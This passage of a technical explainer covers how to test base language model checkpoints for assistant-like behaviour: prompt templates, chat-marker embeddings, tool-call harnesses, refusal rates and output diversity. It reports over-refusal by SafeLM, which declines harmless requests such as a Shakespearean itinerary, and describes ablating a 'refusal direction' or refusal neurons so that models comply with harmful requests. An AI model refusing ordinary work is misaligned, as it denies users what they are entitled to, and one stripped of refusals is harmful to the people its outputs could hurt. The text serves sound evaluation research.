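A more serious limitation is that all the questions were mathematical. Text predictors often answer complete questions even without assistant training, and the worked solutions in textbooks make this especially likely for mathematics. The questions also came from the MATH training set. If Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on those problems and their solutions, the checkpoints may have been continuing documents they had seen in training. A perfect score on these questions doesn't establish that Qwen2.5 would reply to a request for a poem or to half a sentence.

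### Accuracy with and without a template

Liu and colleagues next measured accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, using only the two Qwen math checkpoints. They always selected the most probable next token and stopped generation after 3,000 tokens.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 33.1 | 38.2 | 69.0 |
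| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 | 50.6 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 | 61.6 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(The paper prints 0.2 for the 7B model's bare-prompt score on AIME 2024, one of the five benchmarks, but the average only works if the score was 20.0.)

The elicitation gap is negative here because every addition to the bare prompt lowered the model's score. The drop of almost 12 points with the Qwen-Math template is surprising, since that template includes an instruction to box the answer, which is the format scoring programs usually look for. Adding four worked examples, the traditional way to get a base checkpoint to answer, lowered the 7B model's score by more than a third compared with the bare prompt.

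With the R1 template, the model may have scored zero because it wrote broken text, or because it put correct answers where the scoring program didn't find them. The zero can't mean that the model knows no mathematics, but accuracy alone doesn't show which of these happened. A record of whether the model answered the question, ended its turn or repeated labels in each output would have helped.

In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) also evaluated a larger checkpoint, Qwen2.5-32B, without a template because this "clearly outperforms alternative prompts". They used bare prompts for both mathematics and GPQA science questions, though they measured accuracy and didn't count answers.

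The output lengths also give a rough idea of whether the checkpoint can stop by itself. On MATH500, its outputs averaged 603 tokens, with a limit of 32,768. If 2% of them had run to the limit, the average would have been above 655. So the checkpoint almost always stopped by itself, unless the evaluation program cut off the text at a stop phrase, as is common with base checkpoints.

The choice of prompt also changes how much reinforcement learning appears to have taught a model. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in each of the three formats, and with suitable training questions it reached about 40% in all of them. That is a gain of around 32 points over its starting score with the R1 template (7.9%), but only about 7 points over its starting score with the bare prompt (33.1%). Most of the larger gain therefore makes up for a bad prompt, and Liu and colleagues advise more caution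 in claims about what pure reinforcement learning achieves.

A template can also bring out behaviour that people credit to later training. R1-Zero became known for its "aha moments", in which it stops to question its own reasoning. DeepSeek-V3-Base did this in the R1 template before any reinforcement learning. In one response, it breaks off with "*awkward silence*", writes that it is overthinking and starts again.

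### An untested explanation for Qwen2.5

Liu and colleagues suggest that Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Math on questions followed directly by their answers, as one continuous text. They had some reason to suspect this, because Alibaba had used question-answer pairs from a chat model in pretraining. If *q* is the question and *o* the output, training on the joined text maximises

log *p*(*q*, *o*) = log *p*(*q*) + log *p*(*o* | *q*).

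Supervised fine-tuning usually maximises the last term. A model trained on *q* and *o* together would therefore learn to answer questions as a fine-tuned model does, and also to write the questions. Because nothing separates *q* from *o* in the training text, a bare question would match the training format more closely than a chat template would.

Liu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. It fits the results well, but the accuracy scores don't test it because they are what it is meant to explain. A rival explanation is that any checkpoint with enough mathematics in its training text will answer mathematical questions. DeepSeek-Math-7B counts against this because it also specialises in mathematics, yet it answered more often with a template.

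The hypothesis would be fairly easy to test. Liu and colleagues had already continued the pretraining of a small Llama model on joined questions and answers, although they did so to study how far reinforcement learning could improve it. Someone could measure such a model's answering rate in every format before and after the extra data. If the rate became highest for bare prompts only after the extra data, joined text would be enough to cause the Qwen pattern. The experiment would not show whether Alibaba's data had that format.

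### Whether the chat markers have trained embeddings

Anyone with the weights can also look for signs of a template without generating text. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, stored as that token's row in an embedding matrix. During training, an input token's row changes when the token occurs in the text. If the rows for the chat markers still have their starting values, the checkpoint has probably never trained on those markers.

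A token's embedding row can change during training even if the token never occurs. Some training programs shrink all weights slightly at every step, including the rows of unused tokens. Some models also use the embedding matrix to predict the next token, so training changes these rows as it lowers the probability of unused tokens. It is therefore useful to compare the chat markers' rows with those of reserved tokens that have no function. If they look just alike, the markers are probably untrained.

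Nemotron-LD-8B-Base is an unusually clear example. It is a diffusion language model, which can fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing strictly from left to right. NVIDIA built it from a base checkpoint of Mistral's Ministral 3. Qin and colleagues found that the model's rows for the markers that open and close a turn contain only zeros. NVIDIA had put these markers in slots that Ministral used for an image token and for padding, and trained them only when it made the chat version.

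With two rows of zeros, the model receives the same blank input for the start of a turn as for its end. Inside the chat template, it wrote out the role labels as plain text and repeated them. It could still answer math questions, but its scores fell sharply on code, GPQA and IFEval, the test of checkable constraints. A template test that used only math, like the one on Qwen2.5, could easily have missed this problem.

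Qin and colleagues tested a way to add the effects of post-training to a diffusion model without training it again. They used bare prompts for the base checkpoint's main results because the template would have lowered the checkpoint's starting score and exaggerated their method's gains.

They also show how much blank markers can impair a model that does follow instructions. They added the weight changes from Ministral's post-training to the Nemotron base checkpoint, but left the two rows at zero. In the Nemotron template, the resulting model got stuck repeating itself on 12 of 20 IFEval prompts and scored 17.9. In Ministral's own chat format, it got stuck on one prompt and scored 60.8. Twenty prompts is a small sample, but the gap is large. A low score in a template may therefore reflect the markers much more than the checkpoint's ability to follow instructions.

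Thinking markers in a chat template can cause similar trouble. Qin and colleagues report that the base checkpoint of DreamReasoner, another diffusion model, repeated these markers until it reached the output limit, because they had not appeared in its training data. The researchers gave it the plain problem instead.

A non-zero row is weaker evidence than a row of zeros. The smaller Nemotron-LD-3B-Base has non-zero rows for the same two markers, but these could be left over from Ministral's image and padding tokens. Qin and colleagues found 14 token IDs with different meanings in the two families. One of these IDs means padding in Ministral and the end of a turn in Nemotron. If a checkpoint was built from another model, the tester should therefore compare each row with the parent's row for the same ID.

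Comparing the base checkpoint with its post-trained sibling can also help, since a large change in a marker's row shows that the model learned more about the marker during post-training. A small change is only weak evidence of this. Qin and colleagues report that when Alibaba post-trained Qwen2.5, the rows for IDs that never occurred in the data stayed exactly the same, but similar rows in Qwen3 moved slightly.

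A row that training has clearly changed shows only that the token occurred. It doesn't show whether the surrounding text was a helpful dialogue, how much of it there was, or whether the model learned to answer from it. An untrained row doesn't rule out instruction data either. Liu and colleagues' explanation for Qwen2.5 involves questions and answers without markers, and such text would leave the markers' rows untrained.

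To check whether the checkpoint uses its markers, the tester can replace them with reserved tokens whose embedding rows are untrained, keep the rest of the template, and repeat the run. If the answering rate barely changes, the checkpoint was responding to the role labels or to the instruction itself. If the rate falls sharply, or the model stops ending its turns, the checkpoint had learned to use the markers.

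### Sampling from an empty user turn

The tester can also leave out the instruction and end the prompt at the point in the template where the user's message should begin. The checkpoint then writes the message itself.

Pretraining usually teaches a model to predict the questions as well as the answers. If the training text contained many conversations in this template, the model will likely continue an empty user turn with the kind of request that appeared there in training. The tester draws perhaps a thousand samples, at a moderate temperature so that they vary, and counts how many read as requests to an assistant. The tester can also count how many close the user's turn, open the assistant's turn correctly and go on to answer, since this takes knowledge of the whole format.

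Comparison requires the same number of samples from each of three other starting points: an empty document, a plain "User:" label, and the template with its markers replaced by reserved tokens. The plain label is included because it is enough to make many text predictors write a question. If the real template produces requests far more often than any of these, the checkpoint has probably associated the template's markers with instructions.

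A tester may even be able to identify the data by searching the samples for long matches with public instruction datasets, such as the SFT-style data from NVIDIA that went into the Italian model EngGPT2. Several long, distinctive matches would be much stronger evidence than any answering rate, because they would point to particular documents. However, the matching text may have come from web pages that copied those datasets.

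If the checkpoint produces ordinary web prose from an empty user turn, it may still have been trained on instruction data that used plain labels, another template or no markup. The proportions in the samples are also a poor guide to the training mixture, because they reflect only what tends to follow this particular marker. For example, half the samples could be about programming even if half the instruction data was not.

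### Tool calls as a harder test of the template

Writing a tool call is a harder test of whether a checkpoint knows its sibling's conventions than answering a question in a template. The answer only has to be in ordinary language, but the tool call has to follow an exact format or the program that reads it will reject it.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared base checkpoints with their post-trained siblings on three benchmarks that require a series of actions. It tested eight of the base checkpoints on each benchmark in two setups. The first used the sibling's chat template and the sibling's own parser for tool calls. The second used a plain-text harness that Oh and colleagues had designed for base checkpoints.

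The harness lists the available tools as Python functions and requires calls in JSON, a common data format. It uses these formats because, in early trials, base checkpoints read Python functions best and wrote JSON most reliably. Plain headings mark the user, assistant and tool text. The prompt explains the format but contains no solved example.

The difference was greatest on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks whether a model's calls leave a simulated system in the correct state. These are some of the success rates for a single attempt:

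| Model | Base, sibling's template | Base, harness | Sibling, own template | Sibling, harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 32.8 | 78.0 | 7.5 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.0 | 13.2 | 33.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 | 19.1 | 35.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 25.9 | 14.9 | 58.9 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.9 | 33.8 | 69.8 | 48.5 |
| Average of all eight | 5.6 | 15.6 | 42.8 | 16.3 |

Six of the eight base checkpoints solved no tasks in their sibling's template, even with 32 attempts at each. They did not fail for lack of ability. In the harness, the Gemma 4 base checkpoint solved 86.5% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts, slightly more than the 83.0% its sibling solved in its own template.

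In the same templates, the six checkpoints succeeded in 16% to 56% of single attempts on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, so the templates didn't make them useless in general. The harness made little difference there on average. The zeros on BFCL probably come from the format of the calls, but Oh and colleagues changed the prompt and the parser together, which makes the cause hard to isolate. A checkpoint that misunderstood the task and one that wrote a sensible call in the wrong format would both have scored zero.

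The two Qwen3.5 base checkpoints are the exceptions, because they already produced calls that their siblings' parser could read. This is a good reason to suspect that their training text included calls in that format, but it isn't proof. A template can also spell out the format, and a checkpoint that follows instructions well could then use it without having seen it in training. The two Qwen2.5 checkpoints in the comparison, with 3 and 32 billion parameters, scored zero, although Liu and colleagues had found that other Qwen2.5 checkpoints answered every mathematical question. A checkpoint that answers questions therefore may not be able to use its sibling's tool format.

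The harness also has to stop the checkpoint from writing everyone else's turns in the conversation. Oh and colleagues explain that a base checkpoint would otherwise keep writing and eventually invent the tool's response. Their program therefore cuts off the output as soon as it contains a heading for the user or for a tool's output. This is sensible for measuring task success, but it hides the further turns that a template test should count. A tester can recover the count by logging how often each heading triggered a stop.

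The post-trained siblings did much worse in the harness than in their own templates, which makes it hard to choose a common format. In the harness, the base checkpoints averaged 15.6 on a single attempt and their siblings averaged 16.3, so post-training appears to have added almost nothing. In the siblings' templates, the averages were 5.6 and 42.8, and most of the base checkpoints appear unable to use tools at all.

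## Whether the checkpoint refuses requests without safety training

A base checkpoint that refuses harmful requests already seems partly like an assistant, because many people assume that models learn to refuse only in post-training, from examples of refusals. But a checkpoint can also fail to help because it can't interpret the request or because it continues the text instead of answering. A refusal test has to separate these failures from real refusals.

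### Matched requests in a fixed format

The tester needs to measure refusal rates separately for harmful and harmless requests. The harmless set is there to detect a checkpoint that declines everything, and it works best when its requests look like harmful ones. XSTest, a public benchmark with 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, follows this approach. One of its safe prompts asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, and one of its unsafe prompts asks how to commit a massacre. A checkpoint that refuses any request containing a violent word would wrongly refuse the first as well as the second. Harmless requests without such words, such as asking for a recipe, wouldn't reveal this error.

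Every request should go to the checkpoint in the same format, because the format can affect whether the checkpoint responds, and it can't refuse a request it doesn't respond to. Suppose a checkpoint refuses 30 of 100 harmful requests, complies with 30 and only continues the text after the other 40. Its refusal rate is 30%, but it refuses half of the requests it responds to. A second checkpoint that refuses 30 and complies with 70 has the same refusal rate but is much less likely to refuse when it responds. The tester should therefore also publish the share of harmful requests the checkpoint responded to.

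### Opening phrases and judges

Scoring refusals takes the least compute when a program checks whether the output opens with a common refusal phrase, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". This check gives the same result every time, but it misses refusals with unusual wording, which base checkpoints are more likely to produce than chat models. A judge model can instead read the request and the whole response. WildGuard, a moderation model, separately labels whether a response refuses and whether it contains harmful content.

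The two labels are necessary because a response can both refuse and comply, or do neither. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used both a phrase search and a judge for this reason. Its fairly small models sometimes wrote unrelated or incoherent text, and sometimes apologised and then gave the harmful content anyway.

Their results show both problems. They used adversarial prompts to attack a model trained without their safety method, on two sets of harmful requests. On the first set, 89.9% of the outputs contained no recognised refusal, but the judge found that only 21.2% complied, so at least two-thirds neither contained a recognised refusal nor complied. On the second set, 33.9% contained no recognised refusal and 35.7% complied, so some outputs must have contained a refusal phrase and still complied.

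A phrase search can undercount or overcount refusals, and a low rate of harmful responses doesn't mean that the model refused the other requests.

### The first comparison of base and chat models

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, the best-known early study, Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection, to the base checkpoints of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. They counted an output as a refusal if it started with a stock phrase, and also read through outputs as a check. On average, the base checkpoints refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%.

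The equally low refusal rates on harmless requests show that the base checkpoints weren't declining at random. However, the harmless requests in these experiments came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and are easier to tell apart from harmful requests than the harmless look-alikes in XSTest.

The 48% also combines three prompt formats. Qwen's base checkpoint worked with its family's chat template, so Kissane and colleagues used it unchanged. Gemma's base checkpoint mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given its own template, so they renamed the assistant's role label and added colons after the labels. For LLaMA, they used plain user and assistant labels. They warn against putting too much weight on the exact rates, since small edits to a prompt can change a base checkpoint's output considerably. With only 100 requests, a rate near 50% for a single model has a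 standard error of 5 percentage points.

A note later added to the study cites other researchers' earlier findings of refusals in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 1 7B. Refusal in base checkpoints was therefore not limited to the study's three models.

### Chatbot-like refusals and claims not to understand

LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests. It is the only one of the three checkpoints whose web training text predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were often short and blunt, while Vicuna, the chat model made from it, gave long moral explanations. The Qwen and Gemma base checkpoints' refusals were more similar to those of their chat versions.

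Kissane and colleagues also describe "incompetent refusals", in which the model responds that it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out. These were common when the researchers artificially increased LLaMA's tendency to refuse. Such replies may have little to do with safety, because a person in a novel or a forum thread might say the same thing about a harmless question. LLaMA's outputs were also often poor in general, sometimes only repeating the instruction.

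A tester can tell these cases apart by recording the style of each output, for example when the request is for an email that tricks someone into revealing a password.

| Output | Type | Likely result of a phrase search |
|---|---|---|
| I cannot help with this, because it could be used to steal from people. | Chatbot-like refusal | Refusal |
| No. | Blunt refusal | Missed |
| I don't understand what you want. | Claim not to understand | Missed, unless the phrase is on the list |
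| Write an email that asks for a bank card number. | Continuation | Not a refusal |

A chatbot-like refusal declines the request, gives a reason related to harm, and often offers to help with something else. A reply that claims not to understand the request gives no such reason. If these replies are as common for the harmless requests as for the harmful ones, they reflect the checkpoint's general ability and should not count towards a refusal rate.

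A comment under the post reports a further test on Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the Pile, a public dataset. With plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, the model refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a chat between a curious user and a helpful, polite AI assistant, it refused 100%, though many of these were incompetent refusals.

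The system prompt described a polite assistant and didn't tell Pythia to refuse anything, but polite assistants in ordinary text tend to decline unpleasant requests. Another commenter pointed out that a base model would probably write a "henchman" with far fewer scruples than an "assistant". The rise in refusals from 13% to 100% is an elicitation gap of 87 percentage points. However, the comment reporting these figures gives no refusal rate for harmless requests. Pythia might have declined those just as often with the system prompt, in which case the 100% would reflect a generally unhelpful character rather than sensitivity to harm.

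### Comparing refusal inside the base and chat models

Similar wording doesn't prove that a base checkpoint and its chat version produce refusals in the same way, so Kissane and colleagues also compared the two internally. As a model reads text, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. They recorded these vectors for 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, took the average for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is the "refusal direction". To remove it from an activation vector *h*, they computed

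*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*)*r*,

where *r* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The result contains no component along *r*. They did this at every token and in every layer. In a separate test they added a multiple of the direction instead, in a single layer.

Adding the direction made the base checkpoints refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests and could make them refuse harmless ones too. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base checkpoints. A direction taken from the chat model also worked in the base checkpoint of the same family. This is good evidence that post-training in these two families strengthened a mechanism the base checkpoints already had.

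Removing the direction didn't stop the LLaMA base checkpoint from refusing, so its refusals may depend on something more complicated than one direction. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model than the other two, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that this, rather than the missing ChatGPT text, could explain the difference.

### Recent refusal rates

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) improved on this design in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They tested the base checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B on XSTest, using plain "User" and "Assistant" labels and no chat template. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and judged them with WildGuard.

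Olmo refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts and 5.5% of the safe ones. Since the safe prompts resemble unsafe ones, this is stronger evidence of selective refusal than the 48% and 3% from 2024. Olmo refused the massacre question in all eight responses and the Python question in none of its eight. The published refusal to the massacre question sounds just like a chatbot's and offers to help with information on another topic.

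WildGuard labelled 27.3% of the responses to unsafe prompts as harmful, and about one in six were neither refusals nor labelled harmful. The refusal rate had a standard deviation of 5.1 points across the eight runs, even though each run covered all 200 unsafe prompts, so a single run could easily have given a rate of 50% or 61%.

Much of this variation may come from how the reply begins. When Wang and colleagues supplied the first words of the reply, the refusal rate on unsafe prompts rose or fell substantially depending on the opening, and one opening also made the checkpoint refuse most of the safe prompts. The tester should therefore supply no opening and sample several replies to each prompt. Greedy decoding shows only what follows the most probable opening, so it can give a rather different refusal rate from sampling.

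Refusal rates for other base checkpoints vary widely. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured them for three checkpoints on harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset. It also measured compliance with harmful requests from HarmBench, before and after switching off a small group of neurons connected with refusal.

| Base checkpoint | Refused, BeaverTails, % | Complied, HarmBench, % | Complied with refusal neurons off, HarmBench, % |
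|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.0 | 48.4 | 91.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.2 | 32.7 | 88.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 15.6 | 42.1 | 88.1 |

*Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports in an appendix table that base checkpoints refused 97.5% (Qwen), 47.5% (LLaMA) and 29.5% (Ministral) of 200 harmful requests asked directly. Depending on the version and the test, a Qwen checkpoint can appear almost as strict as a chat model or refuse only about a third of the time. It therefore makes little sense to quote a single refusal rate for a model family, or to rank checkpoints that different researchers tested on different requests.

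Mistral refused least often in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, but it complied less often than Llama. The comparison is rough because the refusal and compliance rates come from different sets of requests. Still, it again suggests that a checkpoint that rarely refuses may be bad at complying.

Yu and colleagues switched off less than 1% of the neurons they searched, and switching off the same number at random had a much smaller effect. This supports the finding that base checkpoints already contain something that produces refusals. But the rise in compliance probably overstates how much refusal had reduced it. The search looked for neurons whose removal would make a network comply with harmful requests, so the neurons it found may include some that hindered compliance for other reasons.

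Post-trained models also vary in how often they refuse. The chat versions in the 2024 study refused 90% of harmful requests, but *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the requests in a harmful benchmark. Some base checkpoints may therefore refuse more often than some chat models. The most informative comparison is between the checkpoint and its own chat version, using the same requests and scoring.

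### Safety text added to pretraining on purpose

Some researchers have deliberately put refusals into pretraining data, which makes it possible to see how such text affects a base checkpoint. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, SafeLM, this way. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a chat model rewrite the moderately harmful ones to explain the risks. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely declines and explains why. They also turned these dialogues into articles about the moral lesson.

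The refusal dialogues are plainly instruction contamination, even though they teach the model to decline. Maini and colleagues also replaced the "User" and "Assistant" labels with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher. A checkpoint trained on this data could learn to refuse without chat labels in the prompt, so a test that used only "User" and "Assistant" might miss part of the effect.

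The test of the base checkpoint used harmful requests rewritten as the beginnings of texts, which the model then continued. This format suits a text predictor because the model doesn't have to recognise a request or a conversation. The attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that led to harmful output, was 44% for a checkpoint with standard pretraining and 11% for SafeLM, the safety-pretrained checkpoint. SafeLM didn't necessarily refuse the other 89% of prompts, since it may have continued many of them with a warning, a change of subject or nonsense.

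Timing also affects the result. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of safety text and the same size of model, with 600 billion training tokens. They trained three models, adding the safety text from the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%, and using only safe web text until then. They trained a fourth model only on safe text throughout.

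With ordinary sampling, the base checkpoints whose training added safety text after 20% or 60% of the run produced the least harmful output. The checkpoint trained only on safe text produced the most. This is evidence against the idea that filtering alone makes a base checkpoint refuse, although the test measured harmful completions, not refusals. The model trained on safety text from the start received the most of it but was not the safest, so a checkpoint's behaviour doesn't depend only on the amount of safety text in its training.

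Li and colleagues' method uses no refusal dialogues. They split the pretraining text into segments of up to about 100 words and inserted a short note after each, marking it as safe or unsafe. After an unsafe segment, they also added the token that ends a document. The attack success rate of their base checkpoint on the completion prompts fell from 9.9% to 2.9%. Part of this drop could come from the model ending its output early. Stopping after half a sentence of harmful text prevents some harm, but it isn't the way an assistant refuses, and neither a phrase search nor a judge should count it as a refusal of that kind.

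The 9.9% rate, for a checkpoint with no safety notes, is slightly lower than SafeLM's 11%. Both models have 1.7 billion parameters, and both groups used the prompts published by Maini and colleagues. But the training data and the amount of training differed, and the details of sampling and judging may have too. A drop measured within one study is much more trustworthy than a comparison across studies.

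### Over-refusal of harmless requests

Safety text can also cause over-refusal, where a model declines requests it should answer. To measure this, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort responses to 300 harmless requests on sensitive topics into four groups: helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The last two count as over-refusal. These groups are more informative than a yes-or-no label, but a base checkpoint needs a fifth group for outputs that continue the prompt instead of responding to it.

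*Safety Pretraining* mentions a modest loss of helpfulness through over-refusal in its introduction, but reports no apparent loss in its results section. Sam and colleagues found that starting the safety text earlier slightly increased compliance with ordinary Alpaca requests, which also suggests that the loss is small.

Li and colleagues disagree, describing the post-trained SafeLM's over-refusal of harmless requests in their tests as severe. For example, SafeLM declines to write a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style without commas, claiming among other things that this style isn't a culturally appropriate way to plan a trip. It also refuses to write an advertisement for a comfortable diaper because the product is for children. Neither request resembles a harmful one, so a test made up only of harmless requests that look harmful could miss such refusals. Ideally, the harmless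 set should also include everyday requests.

On 300 Alpaca requests, SafeLM scored 88.7 for helpfulness, compared with 93.7 for its baseline without safety notes. The five-point drop is noticeable but not severe, and SafeLM's answers beat reference responses more often than the baseline's did (38% against 23%). The safety text in pretraining may not have caused these differences, because the two models also had different post-training.

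The largest difference was on IFEval, which tests whether outputs meet checkable constraints. SafeLM scored 13.1 on the strict measure, and the baseline scored 27.4. Li and colleagues attribute this to over-refusal too. The different post-training data could explain part of the gap, but over-refusal is a plausible cause because a model that declines to write an itinerary usually fails the attached constraints. A low IFEval score from a checkpoint pretrained on safety text may therefore reflect refusals as well as an inability to follow instructions. The tester can check by counting the refusals among the failed outputs.

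## How varied the outputs are and how close they come to the chat model's

The tests so far judge each output separately, but a tester can also sample the same prompt many times and measure how much the outputs vary. A chat model tends to give similar replies each time, while a text predictor should produce a wide range of continuations, because one prompt could belong to many kinds of document. A checkpoint whose outputs barely vary may have picked up an assistant's habits, although low variety also has other causes. If the post-trained sibling is available, the tester can also measure how far the base checkpoint's predictions are from the sibling's.

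### Entropy and the branching factor

If *p*(*v*) is the probability that the model gives to token *v* as the next one, the entropy of that prediction is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The entropy is zero when one token is certain, and log *k* when *k* tokens are equally likely. The branching factor averages the entropy over the *N* tokens of an output and converts the average back into a number of choices:

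BF = exp((*H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*ₙ) / *N*), with *n* = *N*.

An average entropy of 2.5 nats per token is equivalent to a choice among about 12 equally likely next tokens (e^2.5). An average of 0.2 nats is equivalent to about 1.2 tokens (e^0.2), roughly the uncertainty of a 95–5 split between two tokens. Over ten tokens, 2.5 nats per token amounts to about 72 billion equally likely continuations (e^25), and 0.2 nats per token to about seven (e^2).

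A tester should report the branching factor at each position as well as the average, because chat models differ most from base checkpoints in how they begin a reply, and the average doesn't show where the outputs vary. A model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens at each of two steps has an average branching factor of 2. So does a model that splits it evenly among four tokens at the first step and has only one option at the second.

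### Branching factors of base and chat models

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) compares base and chat versions of Llama 2 (13 and 70 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). It uses five tasks: multiple-choice questions, writing that avoids banned words, news articles, short stories, and continuing strings of random tokens.

They drew 50 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At each step they sampled only from the most probable tokens that together covered 90% of the probability, and computed the entropy over those tokens. Under this cut-off, the 95–5 split above would count as no choice, because the more probable token covers 90% by itself. Branching factors are therefore comparable only if the sampling settings match.

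The base checkpoints' branching factors were typically two to five times those of the chat models. The gap was widest at the start of the output, where the branching factor could be 12 for base checkpoints and 1.2 for chat models. An appendix gives these figures as averages, which is hard to reconcile with a two- to fivefold difference overall. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

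The ratio was highest for random strings, at about ten, probably because a chat model responds to gibberish with one of a few stock replies, whereas for a base checkpoint no continuation is much more likely than the others. The chat models also received their prompts in their official templates, so the comparison changes the prompt format as well as the weights.

Yang and colleagues found the smallest ratios for OLMo 2, and suggest that post-training influenced this model less. But the ratio would also be small if the base checkpoint's outputs already varied little, so the base checkpoint's own branching factor is worth checking too.

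The branching factor depends on the tokenizer. A vocabulary of longer tokens tends to give a lower value, so raw values from different model families aren't comparable. The estimates also kept rising as the researchers increased the number of samples from 4 to 64, so they treat the absolute values as lower bounds. The ratio between a base checkpoint and its sibling is more reliable because both use the same tokenizer and have similar sampling errors.

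### Changes along the output and with the prompt

In both base and chat models, the branching factor usually fell as the output grew longer. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of the model's output with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again, so the decline seems to come from the model conditioning on its own text. Post-training lowers the branching factor overall and makes the early drop steeper.

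Base checkpoints often keep writing after they have answered. A longer output includes more of the late, predictable tokens, so its per-token average can be lower than that of a short output with an identical start. Comparing only the first 20 or 50 tokens of every output avoids this problem.

Yang and colleagues found that adding detail to the prompt doesn't consistently narrow the output across all models and tasks. Longer prompts generally lowered the branching factor for news articles, but a longer list of banned words raised it.

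The opening words of the reply had a clearer effect. In another experiment, the base checkpoint of Llama 3 70B wrote most of the text, but the 8B chat model supplied a single word whenever the base checkpoint's most probable token had a low probability. Most of these insertions came early, and the base checkpoint's branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. The drop was slower on multiple-choice questions but still large. Yang and colleagues conclude that base checkpoints already contain the low-variety continuations that chat models produce, and that a word such as "Sure" is enough to start one. The tester should therefore supply no opening words, as with refusals.

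### Comparing repeated samples

The branching factor doesn't show whether two different wordings mean the same thing. Suppose a model chooses evenly between "big" and "large" and then always continues the same way. Its branching factor at that step is 2, but every sample has the same meaning. To measure variety in meaning, a tester has to compare complete outputs.

Counting distinct answers is enough when the answers are short. If 16 samples for one question contain 11 copies of "Canberra", three of "Sydney" and two new questions, there are two distinct answers, and the new questions should be counted separately as continuations. Longer outputs need a similarity score. A common method converts each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the distance between all pairs. The Vendi score uses the similarities between these embeddings to estimate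 the effective number of different outputs. It equals 1 if all samples are identical, and the number of samples if they have nothing in common.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) applied these measures to Olmo 3 7B, which has a published checkpoint from every stage of post-training. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, with the same sampling settings for every model.

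| Olmo 3 7B | Average distance between samples | Share of the base checkpoint's diversity retained |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 0.32 | 100% |
| Reasoning model ("Think") | 0.12 | 38% |
| Chat model ("Instruct") | 0.11 | 34% |

The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell to 1.3, so 16 samples contained little more variety than one. The base checkpoint's lead in variety may be understated, because the shared temperature of 0.6 is lower than the 1.0 its developers recommend for it.

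Counts of distinct words and phrases stayed level or rose while variety in meaning fell, so they would not have shown this change. On creative writing, the reasoning model scored 0.80 for varied wording, against 0.23 for the base checkpoint, but its stories were much more alike in meaning (average distance 0.20, against 0.54). Yang and colleagues likewise found no consistent relationship between the branching factor and the share of distinct phrases.

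Some of a base checkpoint's variety comes from mistakes, since there are more ways to be wrong than right. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only correct outputs on six tasks. On IFEval, 83.4% of the drop in diversity remained, so fewer mistakes explained little of it. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained. A tester who compares a weak base checkpoint with a strong sibling should also compare only correct outputs, or the weaker model will look more creative because it fails more often.

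The Olmo result also shows that a base checkpoint can be both varied and assistant-like. This checkpoint refused more than half of the unsafe XSTest prompts, and its developers had put it through 100 billion tokens of mid-training, yet its outputs were far more varied than its siblings'. However, the diversity tests used different prompts from the refusal test.

### Stories, topics and random numbers

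*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measured variety on an open-ended task in which base and chat models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled each story on eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location and the genre, and the score was the average entropy of these labels. The chat models scored well below their base checkpoints in every family tested, even when the prompt requested several different stories.

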